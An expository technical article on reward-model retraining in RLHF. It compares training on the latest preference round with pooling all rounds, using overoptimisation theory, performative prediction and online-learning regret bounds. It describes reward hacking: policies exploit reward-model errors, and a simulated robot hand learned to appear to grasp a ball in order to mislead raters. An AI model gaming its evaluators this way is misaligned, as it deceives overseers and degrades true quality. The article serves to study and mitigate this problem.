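# Keeping or Discarding Earlier Preference Data When a Reward Model Is Retrained

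## The retraining loop and the choice of training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. Raters choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that raters often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, especially where qualities such as tone or politeness matter and no single answer is correct.

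The reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and a language model trained hard against it tends to produce responses that score well but aren't good. Developers commonly address this by collecting new comparisons of the trained model's responses, retraining the reward model, and training the language model again. After a few rounds, they have accumulated old comparisons, many of which involve responses the language model no longer produces. Each time they retrain, they must decide whether to keep all, some, or none of these old comparisons.

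### From comparisons to a reward model

In one comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models, a user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred that answer. The preference record contains a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, but no grade for either, so the reward model has to infer scores from choices alone.

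The usual bridge from scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Developers fit the reward model by minimising the log loss, −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), averaged over all comparisons. A prediction of 95% adds a loss of 0.05 when the rater agrees and 3.05 when the rater disagrees, so confident errors dominate the fit. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Liu and colleagues therefore advise interpreting a reward model only through the rankings it produces. Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained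 language model by replacing its output layer with one that returns a single number.

### Why the optimised policy leaves the training data behind

The language model in training is the policy, written π(y | x): a rule that gives a probability to each response y to a prompt x. Call the policy before optimisation π₀. Developers look for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

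where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new response probabilities have moved from the old ones, and τ sets the price of moving. The penalty exists because the reward model is unreliable far from π₀. The standard algorithm for the search is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes at each update.

For a fixed reward model, the best policy under this objective is π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ). *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this formula as an idealised version of the training. With τ at 0.5, each extra point of score multiplies a response's relative probability by about 7.4, so responses that π₀ almost never wrote can become common if they score highly enough. But the comparisons that trained the reward model came from π₀, so few or none of them include such responses,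 and the reward model's scores for them are extrapolations. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates this with answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model scores longer answers higher without limit, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps.

The result is overoptimisation: the policy's score on the reward model keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls. Human labels are too expensive to measure this at scale, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a gold reward model, a large model (6 billion parameters) whose verdicts count as the truth, and trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement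 learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

which rises, peaks and then declines. Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the outcome. The KL penalty did less than its purpose suggests: in their runs it halted the policy sooner but gave no better gold score at a given distance, though they warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Aouad and colleagues derive a ceiling on the achievable gain that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. The predicted dependence on M fitted well in their tests, which used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly, so by this law, a retraining rule that only adds more comparisons yields limited gains. However, every response in their comparisons came from one fixed policy,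 and they leave adaptive collection to future work. Their law therefore describes the value of more data of the same kind, whereas old and new comparisons in a retraining loop concern different kinds of responses.

These curves illustrate Goodhart's law, the adage that people spoil a measure by aiming at it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that optimising a proxy at first improves the true objective too, until the correlation between them breaks down and further optimisation does harm. Developers can respond by repeatedly correcting the proxy with fresh judgements of the outputs the policy now produces. The choice of training data then determines what each correction retains from earlier ones.

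Gao and colleagues quantify this reply. If developers divide a total distance d into k equal stretches and retrain the reward model before each, the final gold score is β · d · log k higher than after a single run of the same total distance. The calculation assumes that α and β stay constant across stretches, so that each retrained reward model is as reliable around its own starting policy as the original was around π₀. Whether that holds depends partly on the training data, and the formula has no term for whether developers keep the old comparisons.

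### The steps of the loop

Write Fₖ for the fresh comparisons collected in round k and Tₖ for the set on which the reward model of that round trains. In the algorithm that Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, lay out, a round then runs as follows:

1. The previous round's policy, πₖ₋₁, writes two responses to each of a set of prompts, and raters (or a gold reward model) pick the better one. These comparisons make up Fₖ.
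2. The developers combine F₁, …, Fₖ into the training set Tₖ.
3. They fit a reward model Rₖ to Tₖ with the log loss, starting from the same initial checkpoint in every round.
4. They optimise a policy against Rₖ, which gives πₖ.

The data rule in step 2 determines the training set Tₖ. Latest-only training uses Tₖ = Fₖ, and pooled training uses Tₖ = F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fₖ. Partial retention combines Fₖ with the last few rounds, a random sample of the old comparisons, or all of them at reduced weight. All three rules minimise a weighted sum w₁L₁(φ) + … + wₖLₖ(φ), where Lᵢ(φ) is the average log loss on Fᵢ of a reward model with parameters φ. Latest-only training puts all the weight on Lₖ. Pooled training weights each round by its number of comparisons, so with rounds of equal size the newest data make up half of the total in round 2 and a quarter in round 4. Partial retention can set the newest round's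 share anywhere between its pooled value and 1, but that share is then an extra setting to choose.

Wolf and colleagues experimentally compare three options, which they call "take last", "concatenate" and "sample". Their sampling rule keeps Tₖ at a constant size by drawing a subset from every round, including the newest, so it drops some new comparisons as well as old ones. Concatenation keeps every comparison, but the computation needed to fit the reward model grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

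Old comparisons can also influence later rounds if developers average the new reward model with earlier ones or start the new policy from πₖ₋₁ instead of π₀. The loop may therefore retain much of the information from old comparisons even under latest-only training. But because step 3 starts from the same checkpoint each time, a freshly fitted Rₖ can learn from old comparisons only if they are in Tₖ.

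### A model that changes its own data

The loop has a feature that ordinary statistics does not cover: the reward model shapes the policy, and the policy produces the responses on which developers will next judge and retrain the reward model. Performative prediction is the theory of models whose deployment changes their data in this way. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, build it on a distribution map D(·), which assigns to each setting φ of a model's parameters the distribution of data that arises once the model is in use. With ℓ(z; φ) for the loss on a data point z, they define:

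- The performative risk of φ is the average of ℓ(z; φ) over data from D(φ), that is, the model's loss on the data it brings about itself. A performative optimum is a φ with the lowest performative risk.
- Repeated risk minimisation refits the model each round to the data that the previous model brought about: φₖ₊₁ is the φ with the lowest average loss on D(φₖ).
- A stable point is a φ that already has the lowest average loss on its own D(φ), so that refitting returns the same model.

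A stable point need not be an optimum, as an example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. A coin comes up heads with probability ½ + μx + εθx, where x is +1 or −1, and a model with the single parameter θ predicts ½ + θx. The prediction shifts the true probability in the same direction, with strength ε. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. Starting from θ = 0, refitting gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to the stable point 0.25, where the predicted probabilities match the true ones. The performative optimum under squared loss is 0.33. There, the model predicts 83% heads for x = +1 when the true probability is 77%, but the more extreme prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict, which lowers the overall loss.

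Neither a stable point nor a performative optimum guarantees that a reward model will produce a good policy. A reward model's performative risk measures its error in predicting comparisons between its own policy's responses, and this error could be low because the responses are easy to tell apart, whatever their quality.

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues describe iterated RLHF in these terms. Optimising a policy for a reward model with parameters φ leads to a distribution D(φ) of prompts and responses. A reward model is stable if developers would get the same model back after optimising a policy against it and retraining it on that policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues conclude that a stable reward model would not be overoptimised. This is a little stronger than the definition allows, since a stable reward model is only the best in its class on its own distribution, and if that class is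 limited, even the best model may misjudge many responses there.

Latest-only training is repeated risk minimisation with a finite sample in place of the full distribution. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, with the full distribution, repeated risk minimisation converges to a unique stable point under certain conditions. One condition is that the distribution map is ε-sensitive, meaning that a change of size s in the parameters shifts the data distribution by at most ε · s in earth mover's distance (roughly, how much probability has to move and how far). Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the loop generally fails this condition when PPO trains the policy, because a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the optimal policy.

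The formula for the optimal penalised policy shows how large the jumps can be. In the experiments, τ was 0.0001. At the exact optimum, raising one response's score by 0.001 would multiply its odds against any other response by e¹⁰, about 22,000. PPO stops well short of the exact optimum, so actual jumps are probably smaller, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee the bound that the theorem needs. A larger τ would make the map smoother. The appendix mentions adjusting the loop to meet the conditions more closely, but doesn't work out how.

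The framework also assumes that a given model always leads to the same data, no matter when developers deploy it. This is plausible if every round's policy is trained starting from π₀. It is doubtful if each round continues training the previous round's policy, because the responses then depend on the whole sequence of earlier reward models. The assumption also fails if the raters change.

### Changed responses and changed judgements

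Between two rounds, the responses may change while raters still judge any given pair the same way. The judgements may also change, so that raters would judge the same pair differently in round 4 than in round 1. Research on performative prediction has a standard example of each case. In the first, loan applicants open or close credit lines to improve their credit scores, which changes their features but, in the usual models, does not change their likelihood of default. In the second, a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because it predicts default, which makes default more likely.

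If only the responses change, the data rule would not matter in the long run for an ideal reward model. Suppose raters prefer y to y′ with probability p and the reward model predicts q. The expected log loss on that pair is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = p. If the reward model can represent the true preferences, some parameter setting φ* gives q = p on all pairs at once. It then has the lowest possible loss on each pair, and therefore on any mixture of pairs. Latest-only training, pooled training and partial retention differ only in the mixture, so given enough comparisons they all have the same best fit.

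The argument also depends on coverage, because pairs missing from the training set do not constrain the reward model. Suppose quality rises with length up to 300 words and then falls, and the reward model is flexible enough to learn this curve. It can learn the rise only from round 1's comparisons between short answers and the fall only from round 4's comparisons between long answers. A language model gives every possible response a nonzero probability, so coverage always holds in theory, but a finite sample will not contain responses that appear once in a billion draws.

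A reward model that can only learn a straight line is misspecified here, because no setting of its parameters fits the true preferences everywhere. The best line slopes upward for round 1 and downward for round 4, and pooling the rounds yields a compromise that depends on the size of each. More data do not fix this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat misspecification as the normal case and attribute overoptimisation to it. The parameters that best fit the starting policy's responses generally differ from those that best fit the current policy's, even with unlimited data from the starting policy. On their account, the rule for keeping or discarding earlier data therefore matters even when raters are perfectly consistent.

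To use old comparisons in place of new ones, Ackermann and colleagues weight each old comparison by how much more likely the current policy is than the old one to produce its two responses. The probability that the rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of this weight, and it cancels only if raters would still judge the pair as they did when they first saw it.

In experiments with a fixed gold reward model, the labeller never changes, so the results can inform the choice of data rule only for cases where the responses change. These experiments also leave out errors that raters make consistently. Gao and colleagues recall a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If raters are misled by such behaviour in every round, old and new comparisons contain the same mistake, and a reward model learns it under any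 data rule.

Changed judgements are a different problem, which a more flexible reward model does not solve. New instructions to raters, a new pool of raters or a shift in what users want can all change p for the same pair. If 60% of raters preferred y to y′ in round 1 and 30% do in round 2, training on equal numbers of comparisons from each round moves the model's estimate toward 45%, which matches neither round. Adding more data from both rounds only brings the estimate closer to 45%. To avoid this, developers can drop the old comparisons, reduce their weight, or give the reward model the round of each comparison as an input.

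## The case for training on the latest round only

During training, the reward model scores only responses that the current policy writes, so a wrong score for any other response does no harm. Supporters of latest-only training therefore want the reward model to be as accurate as possible on the responses it is about to score, and the responses in the newest comparisons are the most similar to those.

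The mismatch that Ackermann and colleagues describe between old comparisons and current responses typically begins right after the first policy update. The estimated direction of improvement for the policy is then generally inaccurate too. Ideally, developers would refit the reward model after every update, but that is computationally infeasible, so even the newest comparisons are slightly out of date by the end of a round.

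Ackermann and colleagues consider collecting fresh labels but reject this as slow and expensive, and reweight the old comparisons instead. In a retraining loop, however, the developers are already paying for fresh labels, and reweighting weakens the guarantee on the model's error. The upper bound on that error grows in proportion to the largest weight, W, and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. With W = 10, reaching the same bound takes about 100 times as many comparisons as it would with fresh data, where every weight is 1.

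Some experimental evidence also suggests that accuracy on the policy's own responses matters most. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compares reward models by their accuracy on the starting policy's responses and on pairs from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but inaccurate on the policy's own responses trained policies badly and tended to cause overoptimisation. But the UltraFeedback pairs did not come from earlier rounds of the same policy, so developers can't infer from this result how much harm their own old comparisons would do.

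Old comparisons also mostly involve weaker responses. A reward model that can distinguish a confused answer from a passable one may be of little use once every answer is passable. Responses can change a lot in a single round. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) reports an average length of 278 characters before PPO and 637 tokens after it. If the units are meant to match, as they presumably are, the length more than doubled.

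Finally, latest-only training keeps the compute needed to fit the reward model constant from round to round. If each round adds n comparisons, ten rounds process 10n comparisons in total with latest-only training and 55n with pooled training. Labelling costs the same under both rules.

### A reward model that can only learn a straight line

The case is strongest when the reward model is misspecified. Take again a quality that peaks at 300 words, and let it equal 3x − x², where x is the length in units of 200 words. The reward model is a straight line, r(x) = ax, with the slope a as its only parameter. For two responses of lengths x and x′, the true difference in quality is

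(x − x′)(3 − x − x′),

while the reward model's difference is a(x − x′). The best slope is therefore about 3 minus the average of x + x′ over the training pairs.

If early responses are spread evenly between 0 and 200 words (x from 0 to 1), that average is 1 and the fitted slope is +2. If later responses are spread evenly between 400 and 600 words (x from 2 to 3), the average is 5 and the slope is −2. Least squares gives exactly these slopes, and log loss gives slopes within about 1% of them. Pooling equal numbers of comparisons from the two rounds gives a slope of 0, provided each comparison is between responses from the same round.

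Suppose two responses are 450 and 550 words long. The shorter one is better by one point, so 73% of raters prefer it. The reward model fitted to the later round predicts 73%, the one fitted to the pooled data predicts 50%, and the one fitted to the early round predicts 27%.

A flat reward model gives every response the same score, so the policy has nothing to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* reports experiments in which the variance of the scores across the starting policy's responses had a correlation of 0.71 to 1.00 with the rise in reward over the first epoch of training. Pooling can also give the slope the wrong sign. If w is the later round's share of the data, the pooled slope is 2 − 4w, so two early rounds and one later round of equal size give +0.67. The policy would then go on lengthening responses that are already too long.

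A reward model trained only on the latest round learns the right direction for current responses, but its slope of −2 on length also gives a 50-word response a higher score than a 300-word one. If the developers optimise hard against this model, responses become short again, the next round compares short responses, and the retrained model's slope returns to +2.

Whether this happens depends on how far the policy moves in each round. Suppose response lengths are normally distributed, with a standard deviation s of 0.2 (40 words) and a starting average of 100 words. Each round starts from the previous round's policy, and the KL penalty measures distance from that policy. Each round then shifts the average length by a · s²/τ, according to the formula for the best penalised policy. This shift is 0.25a for τ = 0.16 and a for τ = 0.04. The table gives the average length in words after each round,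 with rounds of equal size.

| Round | Latest-only, τ = 0.16 | Pooled, τ = 0.16 | Latest-only, τ = 0.04 | Pooled, τ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 250 | 275 | 100 | 500 |
| 3 | 275 | 329 | 500 | 367 |
| 4 | 288 | 366 | 100 | 233 |
| 5 | 294 | 389 | 500 | 153 |
| 6 | 297 | 401 | 100 | 136 |

With the stronger penalty, latest-only training is a form of hill climbing. The reward model's straight line is accurate only near the current length, but each refit corrects it, and the policy settles at the best length even though the reward model cannot represent true quality. Pooled training overshoots because the upward slopes from early rounds still affect the fit. With the weaker penalty, latest-only training jumps between 100 and 500 words forever, and the old comparisons would help by damping the swings. The case for latest-only training therefore depends on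 small steps between rounds.

A quadratic reward model, r(x) = ax + bx², removes the conflict. With a = 3 and b = −1, it matches true quality at every length, so both rules recover the same function given enough comparisons. Developers could locate the 300-word peak from the early round alone.

### How much depends on capacity

Real reward models are large neural networks that can easily fit a curved relationship between length and reward, so the length example exaggerates the problem if length is all that matters. Ackermann and colleagues nonetheless expect reward models to be misspecified in general. They illustrate the consequences with a two-dimensional toy task in which a policy stalls early because the first reward model is accurate only near the starting policy. Refitting the reward model to the region the policy has reached lets training continue to a better result. They refitted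 it by reweighting the original comparisons, so the example supports fitting to current responses but doesn't show that developers must discard old data to do so.

Extra capacity also can't fix a mismatch that comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, any scores that fit both facts imply that 69% prefer A to C. But raters may split evenly on A and C if they weigh different qualities in different pairs. In that case, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, and the best compromise depends on which pairs are in the training set. The size of such mismatches between rounds has to be measured, and the smaller they are, the weaker the case for training on the latest round only.

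### When retraining on the latest data converges

Perdomo and colleagues give the main theoretical result in favour of latest-only training. Their theorem covers repeated risk minimisation, the idealised form of latest-only training, and has three conditions:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the parameters. It curves upward at least as steeply as a parabola with curvature γ, so each fit has a single, well-defined minimum.
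- The loss is β-smooth. Its gradient changes by at most β · s when either the parameters or the data point move by a distance s.
- The distribution map is ε-sensitive, which limits how far the data shift when the parameters change.

Write G(φ) for the model that results from refitting on D(φ). The theorem states that

‖G(φ) − G(φ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) · ‖φ − φ′‖.

If εβ/γ is below 1, refitting from any two different models produces models that are closer together, so retraining converges to a unique stable point from any start. Each round leaves at most a fraction εβ/γ of the distance to that point. At a ratio of 0.5, seven rounds are enough to cut the distance to a hundredth of its initial value. At 0.9, guaranteeing the same reduction takes 44 rounds, and about two thirds of the distance may remain after four.

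The proof compares the two refitted models, G(φ) and G(φ′). For simplicity, suppose neither lies on the boundary of the allowed parameters.

1. G(φ′) minimises the loss on D(φ′), so the average gradient there is zero.
2. Moving from D(φ′) to D(φ) shifts the data by at most ε‖φ − φ′‖. By smoothness, the average gradient at G(φ′) on the new data is then at most βε‖φ − φ′‖.
3. G(φ) minimises the loss on D(φ). By strong convexity, the average gradient at any other point is at least γ times that point's distance from G(φ). At G(φ′) it is therefore at least γ‖G(φ) − G(φ′)‖.
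4. Together these give γ‖G(φ) − G(φ′)‖ ≤ βε‖φ − φ′‖, and dividing by γ yields the theorem's inequality.

Setting φ′ to the stable point gives the rate of convergence. The stable point is also unique, because refitting does not move stable points and so could not bring two of them closer together.

### Why convergence can fail

Perdomo and colleagues show what happens at a ratio of 1 with a model that predicts a single number θ under squared loss, where β = γ. The outcome is always 1 + εθ, so retraining makes 1 + εθ the next prediction. With ε = 0.5, retraining from 0 gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and converges to 2. With ε = 1, it gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable point exists because the outcome is always one above the prediction. With ε = 2, there is a stable point at −1, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3 and 7, moving further from it each time.

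The theorem's other two conditions matter as well. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case in which the loss is linear in θ, and therefore not strongly convex, and retraining alternates between 1 and −1 however small ε is. Adding a quadratic penalty on the parameters makes a convex loss strongly convex, and they do this in a credit-scoring simulation. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and failed to converge for large ones. Only the smallest value, 0.01, satisfied the theorem's condition, so retraining can converge even when the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

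The general guarantee cannot be improved, however. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves this with the loss (γ/2)‖θ − (β/γ)z‖², where the data z are normally distributed around εθ. The best fit is β/γ times the average of z, so each round multiplies θ by exactly εβ/γ. Any faster rate for latest-only retraining needs stronger assumptions, though the paper also shows that mixing in past distributions can help in some settings.

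In the length example, meeting the condition can keep responses well short of the best length, 300 words. Suppose the developers start every policy from π₀, which averages 100 words. This fits the framework's assumptions. Each refit then multiplies the slope's distance from its stable value by 2s²/τ and reverses its sign. With s = 0.2, retraining converges only if τ is above 0.08, and the stable average length is then below 200 words. A weaker penalty has a stable point closer to 300 words, but retraining generally won't converge to it. Starting each round from the previous policy removes this conflict, as the table showed, but the theorem then no longer applies.

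### From the theorem to neural reward models

Perdomo and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples, which is closer to what developers do. It halves the permitted sensitivity, to ε < γ/(2β), and requires a number of samples per round that grows as (1/(εδ))ᵐ, where δ is the desired distance from the stable point and m is the number of dimensions of a data point. With ε = 0.4, δ = 0.1 and m = 10, that term is already about 10¹⁴. This is a worst-case bound, and real problems may need far fewer samples. Still, latest-only training estimates each reward model from a single round's comparisons, and the theorem gives little assurance when there are few of them.

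Strong convexity in the parameters also fails for neural networks. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this condition by requiring strong convexity in the model's predictions instead. Their condition for convergence is

√(Cε) · M/γ < 1,

where γ is now the curvature of the loss in the predictions and M is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to them. The sensitivity ε now limits how far the data shift in χ² divergence, a stricter measure than earth mover's distance, and C ≥ 1 allows for differences between the distributions on which the predictions are compared. If the set of functions that the network can represent isn't convex, they prove convergence only to a small neighbourhood of a stable model.

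Even this condition is hard to meet with a reward model trained with the log loss. If the prediction is the difference between two scores, the gradient never exceeds 1, but the curvature is only 0.0066 at a difference of five points. If the scores can differ by that much, √(Cε) must be below 0.0066, so the policy's responses could change only very slightly when the reward model changes. With the small τ in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, they may change a great deal. In theory, then, gradual changes in the policy are the main thing that helps latest-only training to settle, but the theory doesn't guarantee that RLHF as developers practise it will converge.

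### What a stable point guarantees

A stable reward model avoids the particular error that Ackermann and colleagues describe, because it is fitted to the current policy's responses rather than an earlier policy's. A stable point also gives the loop a natural place to stop.

A stable point can still be a poor one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every performative optimum, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that this bound can be uninformative. In their example the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ² and the data z always equal εθ, so the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, retraining shrinks θ by a quarter each round and converges to 0. But the performative risk is then −0.25θ², which is highest at 0, so retraining converges to the worst model available.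 The gap between this model and the best one grows without limit as the allowed range of θ widens.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that a problem can have more than one stable point. The starting policy can then determine which one the loop reaches. Suppose quality in the length example had a second, higher peak at 900 words. Latest-only training that started at 100 words and moved in small steps would still settle near 300. The newest comparisons would then all be between responses of about that length, so refitting the reward model on them could not reveal the higher peak.

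## The case for training on every round so far

A comparison can teach a reward model only about features on which the two responses differ. Suppose the policy pads its answers with repetition in round 2, and raters mark the padding down. By round 3 the padding has gone, but the policy now flatters the user, and raters mark that down too. Under latest-only training, developers fit a fresh reward model to round 3's comparisons alone. It learns to penalise flattery, but the developers have discarded the comparisons that would teach it to penalise padding, so the next policy may start padding again.

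### What latest-only training forgets

Suppose a reward model scores responses as r = a · padding + b · flattery. If two responses contain the same amount of padding, the a term cancels out of the score difference, so that pair has no effect on a. If 30% of round 2's responses contain padding, about 420 of every 1,000 comparisons pair a padded response with an unpadded one. If the share falls to 0.1% in round 3, only about 2 in every 1,000 do. Pooled training keeps the round 2 comparisons that can be used to estimate a.

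The argument assumes that a reward model trained on data without padding will score padding too highly, but it may not. The model may score padding low because of its pretraining, or because learning to penalise flattery also led it to penalise other empty text. If it scores padding neutrally, the policy gains nothing from padding itself, but may still pad when padding accompanies something that scores well, such as thoroughness.

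There is some reason to expect round 3's reward model to favor padding rather than be neutral about it. The first reward model came from the same checkpoint, had also seen little padding, and scored it highly, which is why the policy padded in round 2. The risk is greater if every policy starts from π₀, because the KL penalty then does not keep the new policy close to one that has stopped padding.

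*HPSv3++* (2026), on a reward model for generated images, gives indirect evidence that a reward model may have only weak preferences about unfamiliar flaws. Before the model was trained on images from a newer generator, its scores for that generator's images of the same prompt had a standard deviation of 2.79. After training, the standard deviation was 5.63. For an older generator whose images were already in the training data, it barely changed, from 3.53 to 3.65. However, the spread of the scores doesn't show whether the model ranked the images correctly.

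The same paper warns that fine-tuning on new comparisons alone may cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on new data. Its training method therefore checks each update against a batch of old comparisons and removes the part of the update that conflicts with them. *FLoRA* (2025), which adapts robots' reward functions to new preferences, also tries to prevent forgetting.

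A model can partly retain earlier preferences after training on new ones. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) studies direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. After training for harmlessness and then for helpfulness, the policy's margin in favour of harmless responses fell 24%, from 0.925 to 0.707. But the second stage started from the weights produced by the first. A reward model retrained from the original checkpoint does not, so this result may understate what is lost by training it on only the latest round.

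### Follow-the-leader and regret

The forgetting argument has a mathematical counterpart in online learning, the theory of choosing a model again and again as data arrive, without assuming that the data come from a fixed distribution. Let Lᵢ(φ) now be the expected loss on round i's pairs. Write φᵢ for the reward model in use when those pairs arise: developers fitted it to rounds 1 to i − 1, and its policy then wrote round i's responses. For φ₁, take any starting model. The regret after N rounds is

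Regret = L₁(φ₁) + … + L_N(φ_N) − min over φ of [L₁(φ) + … + L_N(φ)].

The first sum is the total loss of the models the developers used, each on the data that arose while it was in use. The second is the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than N, the developers' average loss per round approaches that of the best single model or falls below it.

Follow-the-leader chooses the model with the lowest total loss over all past rounds. Pooled training does the same when the rounds are equal in size and large enough to estimate each round's loss Lᵢ accurately.

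Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, illustrates the rule with a guessing game. In each round an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the player tries to guess it, and the player's loss is the squared error. Following the leader means guessing the average of all the numbers so far. After T rounds, the regret of this strategy is at most 4 + 4 ln T, even if the adversary sees each guess before picking a number. That last condition matters for reward models because developers optimise the policy after fixing the reward model, and the policy exploits whatever errors the reward model has.

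The logarithm comes from how little the leader moves in later rounds. The proof has four steps:

1. Imagine developers who could fit round i's pairs before using the model in round i, so that they used φᵢ₊₁ there. Their total loss would be no higher than that of the best single model. Orabona credits this lemma to Hannan (1957).
2. Real developers are one round behind, so their regret is at most the sum of the differences Lᵢ(φᵢ) − Lᵢ(φᵢ₊₁).
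3. If each loss has curvature of at least μ, the total over i rounds has curvature of at least iμ. A new loss with a gradient of at most G then shifts the minimum by at most G/(iμ), and this shift changes the new loss by at most G²/(iμ).
4. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N is at most 1 + ln N, so regret is at most (G²/μ)(1 + ln N).

*A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) gives a version of this bound that is half as large. With G and μ both equal to 1, the smaller bound is 2.8 after 100 rounds, or 0.03 per round.

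Latest-only training has no such guarantee. Suppose the losses alternate between (φ − 1)² and (φ + 1)². After a round with the first loss, latest-only training moves to φ = 1 and has a loss of (1 + 1)² = 4 in the next round. It then moves to φ = −1 and has a loss of 4 again, and this repeats indefinitely. The best single model is φ = 0, which has a loss of 1 in every round. Follow-the-leader uses the average of the past targets, which approaches 0. The table gives the average loss per round when both rules start from 0.

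| Rounds | Latest-only | Follow-the-leader | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 1.94 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.70 | 1.48 | 1 |
| 100 | 3.97 | 1.07 | 1 |

Latest-only training swings in the same way in the length example when the penalty is weak.

Follow-the-leader can also fail if the losses lack curvature. *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (2021) notes that its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds when losses are linear. For example, suppose φ is restricted to values between −1 and 1, and the losses are φ/2, −φ, φ, −φ and so on. From round 2 onward, follow-the-leader incurs a loss of 1 per round, while φ = 0 incurs none.

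This weakness is relevant to reward models because the log loss is nearly flat where the model is confident. Developers can add a penalty on large parameters, which turns the rule into follow-the-regularised-leader. Orabona proves that regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds if the losses are convex with bounded gradients and the penalty grows in proportion to that square root. The average regret then still falls to zero, but more slowly.

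Both bounds apply if developers freeze the neural network and train only a final linear layer, because the log loss is convex in that layer's weights. They don't cover training the whole network, whose loss isn't convex in its parameters.

### DAgger

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) applied this theory to policies that learn to copy an expert. A policy trained only on an expert's driving, for example, has few examples of how to recover from a mistake. One mistake takes it into unfamiliar situations, where it makes more. If its error rate is ε in the situations the expert meets, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the error rate stayed at ε.

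Their algorithm, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developers record each situation and the expert's action in it.
2. They train a policy to predict the expert's actions on this dataset.
3. They run the policy, record the situations it reaches, and ask the expert what to do in each.
4. They add these examples to the dataset and train the next policy on all of it.
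5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In an optional variant, the expert takes some of the actions in early rounds so that a weak policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach.

Step 4 is follow-the-leader, with Lᵢ as the loss on the situations that round i's policy reaches. Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy on the data from all N rounds. If the loss is strongly convex and bounded, and N is roughly proportional to T (up to logarithmic factors), then at least one policy in the sequence has a loss of at most

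ε_N + O(1/T)

on the situations that it reaches itself. This assumes unlimited data in each round. The proof is short once the regret bound is in hand. The policies' average loss on their own situations is at most ε_N plus the average regret, and the best policy can't be worse than the average. A policy drawn at random from the sequence has the same guarantee in expectation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and on handwriting recognition. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, each round added one lap of about 1,000 examples. A policy trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more laps. With SMILe, an earlier method that mixes policies from successive rounds, the kart still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds, while with DAgger it stopped falling off after 15.

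These results show the value of collecting data from the current policy, but latest-only training does that too. The paper's comparison of DAgger with SEARN, another earlier method, comes closest to testing the effect of discarding old data. At its most extreme setting, SEARN replaces the old policy in each round with one trained on the latest data. This setting was unstable in Super Mario Bros., where DAgger outperformed SEARN at every setting tested. In handwriting recognition, however, it did about as well as DAgger, which identified 85.5% of characters correctly.

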